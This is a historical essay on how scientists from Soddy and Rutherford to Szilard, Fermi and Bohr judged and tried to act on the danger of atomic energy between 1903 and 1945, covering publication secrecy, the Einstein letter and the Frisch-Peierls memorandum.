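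According to Sclove, popular and semi-technical journals carried a flood of such articles in 1903 and 1904, not all of them accurate. The theory met surprisingly little opposition, according to Scientific American's *How the "Newer Alchemy" was Received* (1966), and scientists were less hostile than Rutherford had feared. Soddy remembered, some fifty years after the event, that Rutherford had begged him not to use the word transmutation because "They'll have our heads off as alchemists", though Campbell doubts that the wording is exact.

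Leading scientists soon repeated the main point. The chemist William Ramsay told the British Association in 1911 that if radium released its energy as fast as guncotton does, it would make an undreamt-of explosive. Charles Parsons, who invented the steam turbine, warned of an uncontrolled release in his own presidential address in 1919. The same year, Oliver Lodge looked forward to a fuel without ash or smoke and accepted that it might occasionally explode. All three accepted that the energy was there, but none proposed doing anything about the danger.

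In 1922 Aston mentioned a recent newspaper article urging scientists to suppress any result that might lead to the release of atomic energy. He compared its author to the elderly, apelike ancestors who must have grumbled about cooked food and the dangers of fire. The comparison is a fair reply to people who fear every new thing, but it assumes that the harm stays small, as when a fire destroys one village and others can learn from the mistake.

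### Silence in 1915

In November 1915, in the middle of the war, Soddy gave an address in Aberdeen that described a weapon of unheard-of power. The British government paid no attention, and Sclove notes that nobody treated the address as a breach of security. This may be because Soddy was speaking to a local branch of the Independent Labour Party, which opposed the war, and published the text only after the armistice. His lectures at the Royal Institution in May 1915, which included the promise of a private sun for everyone, got more notice, and Trenn found that the journal *Engineering* reviewed them.

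Soddy's address contained nothing that an official could have kept secret, funded or banned. Soddy named no method of releasing the energy, and he could say only that the discovery would come sooner or later, conceivably the next day. He asked his listeners to spend their lives thinking about how to prevent war, which was a reasonable request to make of citizens but not one a wartime ministry could act on.

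### Soddy's reputation

Soddy was near the height of his scientific reputation when he turned to economics. Rutherford had nominated him for the Nobel Prize in 1918 and did so again, successfully, in 1921. But Trenn writes that chemists came to see Soddy as a traitor and economists as a "mischievous upstart", and that people often said he had gone "off the rails" around 1919. Sclove adds that his credibility with the public suffered too.

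He was not completely shut out, and went on writing for *Nature* about politics. In 1935 he led a failed campaign to make the Royal Society more democratic. That year J. D. Bernal, Patrick Blackett and other left-wing scientists invited him to write the foreword to their book *The Frustration of Science*, although he rejected their socialism. He used the foreword to complain that most scientists regard colleagues who stray into social questions as "cranks or impostors". When he died in 1956, the American writer Lewis Mumford praised him for sacrificing his gifts as a chemist, and thought the world would have been readier for nuclear energy if more scientists had been like him.

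Chemists and economists objected to Soddy's theory of money and to his leaving chemistry. This may have harmed his warnings about the atom, though the extent is unclear. Readers who thought him a crank about banking had an excuse to ignore him about bombs too. But the scientist who attacked those warnings most fiercely used arguments from physics.

### Millikan and the popcorn man

Robert Millikan led the California Institute of Technology and had won a Nobel Prize for measuring the charge of the electron. On 4 September 1928 he gave an address in New York when he received a medal from the Society of Chemical Industry, and *Science* printed it on 28 September. In the address, *Available Energy*, Millikan (1928) set out to show that the atom offered neither boundless power nor any danger of blowing up the planet.

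Millikan combined Einstein's equation, under which a nuclear change releases energy only if mass disappears, with Aston's latest atomic weights. Together they showed that no element with an atomic weight below about 100 could release energy by throwing out an alpha particle. Such elements make up more than 99% of all matter. They are already in their most stable state, so man could break them apart only by putting energy in, or, as Millikan put it, "by the sweat of his brow".

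That left the rare heavy elements. Millikan conceded that their energy might "keep the corner peanut and popcorn man going" on a few street corners in the larger towns, "but that is all".

He admitted that building heavier elements out of hydrogen would release practically unlimited energy. But he thought this happened only in the extreme cold between the stars, and that cosmic rays, penetrating radiation from space, were the "birth-cries" of new atoms there. He therefore saw not even a remote likelihood that people would ever use the hydrogen in the oceans for energy, and expected them to be living on sunlight a billion years later.

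Millikan was right about the common elements, and he corrected a mistake by Rutherford and Soddy, who had supposed in 1903 that every element holds energy that decay could release. Soddy's picture of the Earth as a storehouse of explosives depended on that mistake. Millikan was wrong about hydrogen, which fuses in the hot centres of stars. His argument from rarity was also weak, even given what was known in 1928. A tonne of average rock contains about 2.7 grams of uranium, which would give off as much heat by decaying completely as nearly two tonnes of coal give off by burning. The real obstacle was that decay is naturally slow, and Aston's measurements gave no reason to think that this obstacle was permanent.

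Sources often date the popcorn remark to 1929 or 1930, probably because Millikan returned to the subject in his presidential address to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Science News published *Sub-Atomic Energy and “Science Sins”* on 11 January 1930, which suggests that he had given the address by then. A New Zealand paper, the *Waikato Times*, reported it that March under the headline *Science Will Save Mankind*. Millikan said that people who feared some bad boy among the scientists would blow up the Earth could "sleep in peace", because the Creator had put "some fool-proof elements" into his handiwork.

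In 1928 Millikan had blamed this fear on unnamed humanists, but Badash and colleagues show that his real target was Soddy, whom he accused of having first "raised the hobgoblin" of dangerous atomic energy. Millikan's argument addressed Soddy's fear of a planetary explosion but not his fear of war. If the common elements cannot release energy by breaking up, one breaking atom will not set off the whole planet. But a weapon needs only a few kilograms of the right material, so the rarity of heavy elements is little protection against war. Millikan discussed war separately and optimistically, pointing out that explosives and fertilisers are basically the same thing. He said that every scientific advance finds ten peaceful uses for each destructive one, and concluded that science was already abolishing war.

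### What Rutherford called moonshine

In the spring of 1932 *Reynolds's*, a popular British newspaper, announced on Rutherford's authority that his laboratory had split the atom. *The importance of being Ernest*, in New Zealand Geographic, quotes the newspaper's claim that this might multiply the electrical power available to mankind 160 times. Another paper promised an end to "irksome manual labour". Badash and colleagues think irritation with such stories probably prompted the most famous denial, which Rutherford delivered to the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933.

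People usually quote the speech in one of several versions, all from reporters. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), on the physics blog Backreaction, quotes two that differ in how much they rule out.

| Version | What Rutherford called moonshine | Limits on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| *The Times*, 12 September 1933 | Looking for a source of power in "the transformation of the atoms" | The sentences before it concern protons, and deny that "on the average" one could gain energy "in this way" |
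| *Nature*, 16 September 1933 | Looking for power in "atomic transmutations" | None |
| Quoted by Badash and colleagues | Saying that we can use atomic energy | "With the means at present at our disposal" and with present knowledge |

Today in Science History's *Moonshine Quotes* credits *The Times* with another wording, in which the energy from breaking down the atom is "a very poor kind of thing". In *Nature*, Rutherford seems to dismiss atomic energy in general, while in *The Times* he is judging one method. *The Times* is the better guide to what he meant because it printed several connected sentences the next morning, while *Nature* gave a one-line summary. However, the last clause in *The Times* is also broad.

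The method came from Cockcroft and Walton's 1932 experiment, in which a proton that split a lithium nucleus released about 17 MeV. For a proton with an energy of 0.5 MeV, that was a 34-fold gain, so Rutherford could say that a single event yields far more energy than the proton supplied. *Reynolds's* probably got its figure of 160 from a similar comparison, using a slower proton.

But only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. A hundred million protons of that energy carried 50 million MeV in total, and the single reaction they caused released 17 MeV. The experimenters therefore put in about three million times as much energy as the reactions released, not counting the energy the machine itself wasted.

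An American newspaper asked several scientists about Rutherford's speech. Isidor Rabi of Columbia University and two chemists agreed with him. The New York physicist H. H. Sheldon did not believe that scientists had finished discovering new principles. Ernest Lawrence, who was building larger accelerators at Berkeley, called closing the gap "purely a matter of marksmanship".

Most protons, like Rutherford's alpha particles, lose their energy to electrons and stop without touching a nucleus, and nuclei are too small to aim at. A stronger beam produces more reactions but uses proportionally more energy. Faster protons do better, but nowhere near three million times better. Rutherford was right about this method, and nobody has made a useful power source by firing protons at solid lithium.

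Neutrons have no charge, so electrons do not slow them down as they do charged particles. A neutron travels until it escapes or a nucleus absorbs it. In a large enough block of material, nearly every neutron causes a reaction, compared with one in a hundred million charged particles. In 1933, however, experimenters could make neutrons only by bombarding nuclei with charged particles, with similarly low odds of success. Neutrons would therefore give useful power only if the reactions they caused released more neutrons.

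Asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, the Russian physicist Lev Landau replied that it seemed to be with charged particles, but that if somebody found a reaction that neutrons started and that released more neutrons, "one is all set". Most famous physicists were more pessimistic. Einstein compared bombarding atoms to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had worked out the first quantum theory of the atom, said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal of using nuclear energy seemed.

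### Did Rutherford believe it?

The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford's later denials were insincere. *Advent calendar #23* quotes his suggestion that they were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible weapon that Rutherford could see coming. If so, Rutherford, the best-known example of an expert who failed to foresee a technology, did foresee it and concealed his view.

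Some evidence suggests that Rutherford took the possibility seriously. In 1916 he had hoped that nobody would make the discovery until there was peace. Around 1930, at a Royal Society social event, he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on the nucleus might one day matter to the country's defence. Hankey thought he meant it. Badash and colleagues find it hard to tell whether the remark was a real intuition or idle talk. Rutherford cannot have had a neutron reaction in mind, since nobody had yet discovered the neutron.

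His lecture in January 1936, for the bicentenary of James Watt's birth, shows more precisely what he thought. He repeated that accelerators used more energy than they released, then said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities, if only a method could be found" of producing them in quantity with little energy. This proves that he had thought about neutrons, but it weakens Jenkin's claim that he was trying to disguise the danger, because he would hardly have told a public audience what was still needed.

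His private letters do not settle the matter either. He once assured his old friend Arthur Smithells, a chemist, that if atomic disintegration had been feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet", and that he slept soundly. If Jenkin's theory were right, we would expect him to show more worry in private than in public. But the letter seems to be about planetary ignition and probably dates from around 1920, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in 1933.

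A simpler explanation of the speech is that Rutherford disliked what he called "loose and uninformed talk" about the dangers of science, and that newspapers had used his name to promise unlimited power when his own laboratory's figures showed the promise was false. He also went on publishing the laboratory's results, which he was unlikely to do if he wanted to delay a discovery. Nor did the speech delay anything, since it provoked Szilard into looking for a way around Rutherford's objection. The evidence supports the view that Rutherford kept an open mind about neutrons, but doesn't show that he misled anyone on purpose.

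### How opinion divided over fission

When Frisch told Bohr about fission in January 1939, Bohr struck his forehead and exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" The discovery came as a shock despite decades of talk about atomic energy because, Badash and colleagues explain, nobody had been prepared to believe that a nucleus could break into large pieces. Optimists had hoped to improve the known reactions, and sceptics had correctly shown how poor those reactions were.

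Their survey of letters, notebooks, newspapers and later recollections shows that opinions differed widely on whether anyone could build a bomb, though not what share of physicists held each view. It also shows that some people changed their minds very fast. When Robert Oppenheimer heard about fission at Berkeley, he produced a proof that it was impossible. A few hours later he saw the electrical pulses from splitting uranium on a screen, and within minutes he suggested that the process should release neutrons. Soon he was talking about power plants and bombs.

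Frisch was slower to see the possibility. When a colleague suggested that fission might lead to a chain reaction, Frisch reasoned that it could not, because uranium deposits would already have reacted. Rutherford had used the same argument in his letter to Smithells. But the survival of the deposits shows only that uranium does not sustain a chain reaction under the conditions in which it now lies in the ground. In 1972 French scientists found that natural ore at Oklo in Gabon had sustained chain reactions nearly two billion years ago, when uranium contained a higher proportion of uranium-235 and groundwater slowed the neutrons.

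In April 1939 Bohr argued to colleagues at Princeton that a bomb was out of the question, because separating enough uranium-235 would take "the entire efforts of a country". He was right that the work would be enormous, but he underestimated what a country at war would spend on it. It eventually cost the United States two billion dollars. Later that month he told the American Physical Society that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could in theory destroy everything for miles around. Wendell Furry of Harvard agreed that a lump a yard across would "tear a very large hole in the landscape", but called the idea of blowing up the world "eyewash". In Britain Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought that nobody could make a bomb. In the Soviet Union the physicist Igor Tamm reportedly told his students that a bomb could now destroy a city to a radius of perhaps ten kilometres.

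Press coverage ranged from dismissal to alarm. Washington's *Evening Star* published the first long report on 28 January and said that fission had no present significance as a source of power. On 11 February *Science News Letter* asked its readers to discount talk of blowing the world to bits. Badash and colleagues believe this was the first time anyone had connected fission with explosives in print. In the spring William Laurence of the *New York Times* wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole 100 miles across. That is nearly the size of the crater left by the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs.

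There was much less debate about whether anyone *should* build a bomb. Badash and colleagues found no record of a moral objection from any physicist at the April meeting. They list several scientists who later refused to work on the bomb, but none refused in 1939, and most did so in 1942 or later. Many physicists thought a weapon was a matter for the next generation, if it was possible at all, and those who took it seriously were more afraid that Germany would build one first. The Swiss physicist Auguste Piccard did call fission a "diabolical discovery". The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, who edited the magazine *Discovery*, wrote that nobody could trust people with such a weapon. He still concluded that "There is no ethical problem", because every large laboratory would reach the same results and America had to get there before Germany.

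The argument was already old. In Wells's 1914 novel, the chemist Holsten reasoned that somebody else would make his discovery anyway. *Scientific American* wrote in a July 1939 editorial, "The physicist cannot stop", and added that if the human race got badly hurt, that was "its own funeral".

### "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen"

Ten months later the same magazine printed a one-page article by J. Harrington under this title. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, quotes from it in *Don't Worry*. Harrington described a public alarmed that experiments at Columbia University might blow up New York, and that news of fission research from Germany had suddenly stopped for some months. The reassurance came from an experiment in France, where physicists had put a large mass of uranium under water and started a chain reaction. It soon died away because too few of the released neutrons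 went on to split other atoms.

The French team's experiment was sound. Natural uranium in ordinary water cannot sustain a chain reaction, because the water absorbs too many neutrons. The team warned that their result was perhaps "true only for the particular conditions of their own experiment". Harrington reported the warning, attributed it to French and scientific caution, and added that most scientists thought the result very likely true in general.

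Sandberg's objection is that an experimenter can change the conditions on purpose. A failure under known conditions is reassuring only if nobody can change those conditions, or if there is good reason to expect the same result under new ones. In 1940 physicists were already considering replacing the water with a material that slows neutrons but absorbs fewer of them, such as very pure graphite, or separating out the uranium-235. That spring Frisch, who had once taken the existence of uranium ore as proof that a chain reaction was impossible, calculated with Rudolf Peierls in Birmingham that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's group in Chicago started a chain reaction in natural uranium and graphite, kept it under control and shut it off.

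## Leo Szilard and the attempt to act on the danger, 1933 to 1945

Szilard went further than any other scientist of his time to act on a warning about atomic energy. He first tried to keep dangerous results out of print. In 1939 he helped alert the American government because he feared that Germany would build a bomb, and in 1945 he asked it not to drop atomic bombs on Japanese cities. He could not impose any of this, so each time the outcome depended on people who had their own reasons to refuse.

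### The idea at the traffic light

Szilard left Berlin by train around the end of March 1933, with two suitcases he had kept packed since Hitler took office. In London he helped find posts for dismissed German scholars and considered switching to biology. In *Reminiscences* (1968), transcribed from tapes he made around 1960, Szilard recalled that in September he read in a newspaper that Rutherford had called atomic energy moonshine. He was thinking about this on a walk when he stopped for a red light on Southampton Row, and as he crossed, he realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. He had read Wells's *The World Set Free* the year before and had regarded it only as fiction.

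Many accounts date this to Tuesday 12 September 1933, the morning *The Times* reported the speech. The historian Richard Rhodes does so in *Chapter 1 Moonshine*, an extract from his history of the bomb on the bookseller Powell's website. The evidence for that exact day is thin. Szilard named no day on the tapes, which he made more than 25 years later, and he told the story in two versions. The BBC's *A Point of View* gives the date as October. The place is also uncertain. Hargittai, in *Leo Szilard*, says he was waiting at Russell Square, while UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*, an exhibit from his archive, puts him at the other end of the street and says the exact spot is unknown.

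The first firm date is 12 March 1934, when Szilard applied for a patent. He also remembered having the idea before the Joliot-Curies announced artificial radioactivity that January. If he was right, he had it between 12 September 1933 and that announcement, a period of about four months.

### A secret patent

Szilard did not know which element would work, and his first candidate was beryllium. According to the atomic masses published at the time, a beryllium nucleus was heavier than the two helium nuclei and one neutron it could break into, so a passing neutron might split it and release energy. But the published mass of helium was wrong. By modern values, the fragments are heavier than the original nucleus by the equivalent of about 1.6 MeV, so splitting beryllium uses up energy.

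When Szilard suggested testing a large block of beryllium, the physicist Patrick Blackett told him that he might get money for such fantastic ideas in Russia, but not in England. Szilard then wanted to test all 92 elements in turn. The chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the £2,000 Szilard needed, but failed. A thorough search would have reached uranium, perhaps years before the war. According to Hargittai, Szilard was later glad that he had not begun such a search in Britain, because Germany might then have had the bomb first.

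The patent application described how a chain reaction would behave, including the critical mass below which too many neutrons escape for it to continue. It named uranium and thorium among the elements unstable enough to be candidates. Szilard assigned the patent to the British Admiralty because only a government-owned patent could stay secret. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, the Patent Office accepted it in March 1936, withheld it at Szilard's request and published it in September 1949.

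Historians disagree about why Szilard filed a secret patent. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, thinks he meant to keep the idea from Hitler's scientists. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein told the researcher Katja Grace that Szilard filed a secret military patent to make sure British officials would look at the idea, and that he hoped they would pay for research. In a 1957 letter, Szilard gave the possibility of "violent explosions" as his reason for secrecy and did not mention Germany. He could have wanted both secrecy and official interest. The Admiralty kept the secret but did not fund the research. Wellerstein thinks its lack of interest was reasonable because the idea depended on a nuclear reaction that nobody had observed.

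In 1935 Szilard proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists should share dangerous results only among laboratories in Britain, America and one or two other countries. He predicted that people would call this premature until it was too late. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they disliked secrecy. His patents also made them suspect that he was after money.

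By December 1938 Szilard had run out of promising elements, and on the 21st he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Hahn and Strassmann were then finishing their work on uranium. Szilard heard about it in January and cancelled his letter by telegram.

### Fermi's ten per cent

At Princeton, Szilard's friend Eugene Wigner told him about fission. Szilard saw that the two fragments would contain too many neutrons for their size and would probably shed some. He wanted to reach Fermi and Joliot-Curie, the physicists most likely to have the same thought, and ask them to keep quiet. Then he got soaked in the rain and spent a week or more in bed with a fever. By the time he recovered, Fermi had discussed the possibility at a meeting in Washington. Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction within about a week, so the idea would probably not have stayed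 secret even if Szilard had not fallen ill.

Fermi had just moved from Italy to Columbia University in New York. Szilard asked Rabi, a colleague of Fermi's, to tell Fermi that the possibility of a chain reaction should be kept secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, he said there was only a remote possibility that fission would release neutrons and allow a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said, "Well, 10 per cent." Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". This is Szilard's account, given some twenty years later.

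Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative but disagreed about what that meant. Fermi wanted to play down an unproven possibility, as a careful physicist does with a doubtful result, while Szilard wanted to assume it was real and take precautions. Fermi's approach works well when a mistake can be fixed with a correction in a journal, but poorly when one possible mistake is far worse than the other. Needless silence would have delayed some physicists' credit by a few months, while publishing might have helped Hitler to get a bomb. But Rabi's reply shows only that the danger deserved a precaution. It doesn't address Fermi's doubt that secrecy could work, which events over the next three months partly supported.

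### The campaign of spring 1939

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart uses letters, telegrams and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Szilard explained that uranium might release neutrons and that this might lead to bombs, which would be especially dangerous in the hands of certain governments. He promised to send a telegram if the physicists in New York agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, saying he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was. He did not mention secrecy. The French learned from this letter that they had a competitor.

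Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend and rented a gram of radium. Radium inside a block of beryllium knocks out slow neutrons, so any fast neutrons he detected with uranium nearby had to come from fission. He and Walter Zinn found them in one afternoon, on 3 March. Fermi's team found them too, and the Columbia physicists estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

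German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the next day, and three days later Szilard, Fermi and Edward Teller met in Washington to discuss holding them back. Fermi wanted to publish but accepted the majority's view and arranged for the journal to delay publication. Then they heard that Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had just reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

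Fermi now thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard pointed out that the French had not published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He argued that if the Americans stopped publishing, they would still see the French results but the French would not see theirs, so Joliot-Curie would have to join them. On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf telegraphed a detailed plan to Halban. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record the date of each discovery but hold the paper until it was clearly harmless to print. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

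The plan won more support than its critics had expected. Blackett and Cockcroft backed it in Britain and thought *Nature* and the Royal Society would cooperate. The editor of the *Physical Review* was helping, and a group in Washington also working on fission promised to withhold its results. Bohr doubted that the secret could be kept but agreed to try.

The French replied in early April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because the American press had reported in February that the Washington group had found neutrons. Those were delayed neutrons, which a few fragments release seconds after fission, and their discovery revealed little. Szilard telegraphed an explanation the next day, but the French answered that Joliot-Curie wanted to publish now. On 7 April they sent *Nature* their estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission.

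Joliot-Curie believed in open science, but he and his colleagues also had practical reasons for publishing. They expected power stations long before bombs, and could raise money for the stations only if they were first. They had heard about the pact only from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and Fermi's letter gave them no reason to think that he would keep to it. They also doubted that manuscripts passing among four countries could be kept from the Germans. Any one laboratory could break the agreement by publishing, and the first to publish would get the credit.

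Meanwhile George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, had to decide whether to release the American papers. Szilard had told the physicist Maurice Goldhaber the results under a promise of secrecy. When Rabi visited Illinois and found that Goldhaber knew them, he mistakenly concluded that they had leaked. Pegram decided to publish, partly because of this misunderstanding.

*Nature* printed the French estimate on 22 April, though it was too high (the true average is about 2.5). In Germany the physicist Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry about a possible source of energy, and on 24 April the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth told the War Office that an explosive might be possible. On 29 April a conference called by the education ministry decided to collect all the uranium in Germany. Badash and colleagues add that Abraham Esau, the official in charge, banned exports of uranium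 compounds. The British government began asking about Belgian uranium that same week.

Weart writes that the campaign came "within an inch of success" and that its failure was disastrous. The German letters were direct responses to the French paper, so silence would probably have delayed them. But fission was a German discovery, and any laboratory with a strong neutron source could have counted the neutrons itself, so a delay of some months seems more plausible than a secret kept through the war.

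### The silence of 1940

Once war began in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American physicists continued. In February 1940 Szilard wrote a paper arguing that a reactor of uranium and graphite would work, sent it to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor to hold off publishing it. He also used the paper as leverage by letting Roosevelt know, through Einstein, that it would appear unless the government asked him to withhold it and took some action on uranium.

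The government left censorship to the physicists. That spring Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few, so graphite was suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the number secret, but he agreed not to publish it when Pegram asked. German physicists later made the same measurement and got it wrong, probably because their graphite was impure. They turned to heavy water and never had enough of it. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper in which he predicted that a reactor would turn common uranium into a new element that splits easily. The element was plutonium, the explosive later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to hold the paper back.

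Until then Szilard had been asking people one by one to withhold their papers, which left gaps. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a report from Berkeley on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. The physicists who wrote it had not seen the connection with bombs. British physicists protested, and the embarrassment helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had already begun to organise a better system. Through a committee of the National Research Council, he asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission before they printed it. His committee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a small number of researchers. Authors would keep their claim to priority, and Breit promised to acknowledge their public spirit when the papers appeared. Within weeks he controlled American publication on fission, without any order from the government.

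Breit owed his success more to circumstances than to better arguments. He needed cooperation only from Americans, whereas Szilard's 1939 plan had required rivals in four countries at peace to trust one another. Breit also worked through a handful of editors, so one reluctant laboratory could not block the plan. By then German troops were overrunning France, and Lawrence, at Berkeley, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure.

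In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

### The letter that Einstein signed

Physicists had approached the American government before Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. In March 1939 Fermi gave a cautious briefing on uranium to a group of naval officers and civilian scientists. The Navy offered some money for research, but one of its advisers telephoned a colleague to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist.

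By July 1939 Szilard's calculations on graphite looked promising, and he and Wigner worried that Germany might buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Einstein knew the queen of the Belgians, so they drove to Long Island to find him. He had not heard of the possibility of a chain reaction but immediately understood what it meant. They first planned a letter to a Belgian minister. Then Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, advised writing to Roosevelt and offered to deliver the letter himself. Szilard drafted a short version and a long one, and Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August 1939.

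Einstein told the president that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs. One bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, though it might be too heavy for an aeroplane. He asked only for a contact between the government and the physicists, and for help in obtaining uranium and private money. Szilard added a memorandum with a more exact warning. Researchers then knew only of chain reactions with slow neutrons. If fast neutrons could also sustain one, he wrote, dangerous bombs would be easy to build, and scientists should try again to withhold their results.

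Sachs did not see Roosevelt until 11 October, after war had broken out. Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, which met ten days later. An army colonel told the physicists that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner replied politely that in that case the army's budget might be cut, and the colonel said the physicists could have their money, which came to $6,000. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States did an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

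Official interest then brought new obstacles. In June 1940 Briggs told Szilard, Fermi and the other members of an advisory group that he was dissolving it, because Congress might one day ask why foreigners had recommended the spending. Szilard had wanted secrecy between countries, but the government's later secrecy rules also restricted discussion among colleagues, barring the chemist Harold Urey from discussing the separation of uranium-235 with Szilard or Fermi. Szilard blamed these rules for the Americans' failure to see that a bomb was practical.

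### Frisch and Peierls, and the American change of mind

In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls, both refugees, set out their Birmingham calculation in a memorandum for the British government. The memorandum had more effect than Einstein's letter. Most physicists had imagined a bomb of natural uranium, weighing tons, in which collisions with a lighter material slowed the neutrons. Such a bomb would fizzle, because slow neutrons take so long to reach the next nucleus that the heat would drive the uranium apart first. Frisch and Peierls asked what fast neutrons would do in pure uranium-235.

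Frisch and Peierls assumed that each uranium-235 nucleus presents a target of 10 barns to a fast neutron. A neutron would then travel 2.6 centimetres on average before hitting a nucleus, and a ball of the metal with a radius of 2.1 centimetres, weighing about 600 grams, would sustain a chain reaction. The real target area is much smaller, so a bare ball needs a radius of about 8.5 centimetres, four times their estimate. Its mass is around 50 kilograms, about eighty times their estimate, mainly because mass increases with the cube of the radius. Their mistake made the bomb look easier to build than it was, but an aeroplane could carry even the correct weight.

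Frisch and Peierls estimated that a five-kilogram bomb would equal several thousand tons of dynamite and that its radiation would kill people well after the explosion. They thought no shelter would protect against it, so the only effective answer to a German bomb was the threat of using a similar one. They also warned that such a bomb would kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use.

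A British committee worked on the idea for over a year and reported in the summer of 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Briggs received a copy and filed it without showing it to his scientists. Ord writes that the physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to find out why nobody had answered, and took the results straight to Lawrence. Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, took over the work from Briggs, and late in 1942 the project became an army programme to build bombs. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much on it in the next three years as in the previous three.

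Wellerstein therefore told Grace that the Einstein letter mattered much less than its fame suggests. He doubts that the bomb would have come at a different time without it, because the Navy was already interested and another committee would have formed. He acknowledges that this is speculation, but the sequence of events supports him, because the large American effort followed the British report, not the letter.

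### A warning that helped to build the bomb

Einstein, Szilard, Frisch and Peierls all warned about atomic bombs because they feared Germany would build one. Germany never built a bomb, or even a working reactor. The scientists' warnings helped Britain and the United States start the programme that produced the first bombs, which the United States dropped on Japan, a country with no prospect of making its own.

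After Fermi's reactor first ran in Chicago in December 1942, Szilard shook Fermi's hand and said the day would go down as "a black day in the history of mankind", according to a recording held by the American Institute of Physics. He added that they'd had no choice, because Germany had the knowledge and the people, and could have forced a country without bombs to surrender.

The fear was reasonable given what he knew. The German army had set up an office for the military use of fission before the war began. But warning a government that an enemy could build a weapon also tells it that it could build one itself, and none of the four could limit the bomb to the purpose they had proposed it for. In late 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory soon afterwards because he no longer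 had a reason to be there, but almost everyone else stayed.

### Bohr's appeals in 1944

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned how far the Allies had got with the atomic bomb. He expected the Soviet Union to build one too, and feared an arms race if the Soviets found out about the American bomb only when it was used. He proposed that Britain and the United States tell Stalin about the project, without technical details, before they had a weapon, and open talks on controlling atomic weapons together.

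Bohr met Winston Churchill on 16 May 1944, and the meeting went badly. Churchill spent part of it arguing with his own scientific adviser, and when Bohr asked if he might write to him, Churchill said he hoped the letter would not be about politics. Roosevelt received Bohr warmly on 26 August and seemed to agree with him. But in September Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park that rejected the suggestion that "the world should be informed" about the bomb, which went much further than what Bohr had proposed. They also agreed to look into Bohr's activities in case he leaked secrets to the Russians, and Churchill wrote privately that Bohr ought to be locked up.

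Stalin already had good information from spies, so telling him about the bomb would have given away little. But any controls he accepted in return would have required inspectors inside the Soviet Union, and nothing in his record suggests that he would have let them in. The low risk of trying was the strongest part of Bohr's argument, since a refusal would have left the Allies no worse off than secrecy, which had already failed.

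### The Franck Report and the petition of 1945

In January 1944 Szilard wrote to Bush that governments should control every uranium deposit, by force if necessary. Hargittai quotes his view that this would hardly be politically possible unless bombs "have actually been used in this war". By the spring of 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, Szilard had come to fear that using the bomb would start the arms race he wanted to prevent.

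Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt, arguing that within six years another country might spend $500 million and have enough bombs to destroy most large American cities in one attack. He asked whether the United States should delay using the bomb until it was in a better position to negotiate controls. Roosevelt died on 12 April, before Szilard could deliver it. The new president, Harry Truman, came from Missouri, so Szilard looked for a colleague with connections in Kansas City. Three days later he had an appointment at the White House. Truman's staff sent him to James Byrnes, who would soon become secretary of state.

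Byrnes told Szilard that General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had said there was no uranium in Russia. Byrnes also thought that Congress would want results for the two billion dollars it had spent, and that the bomb might make the Soviet Union easier to deal with in eastern Europe. Szilard had come to warn of an arms race, but Byrnes saw the bomb as an advantage in one. Szilard had rarely been as depressed as he was when he left.

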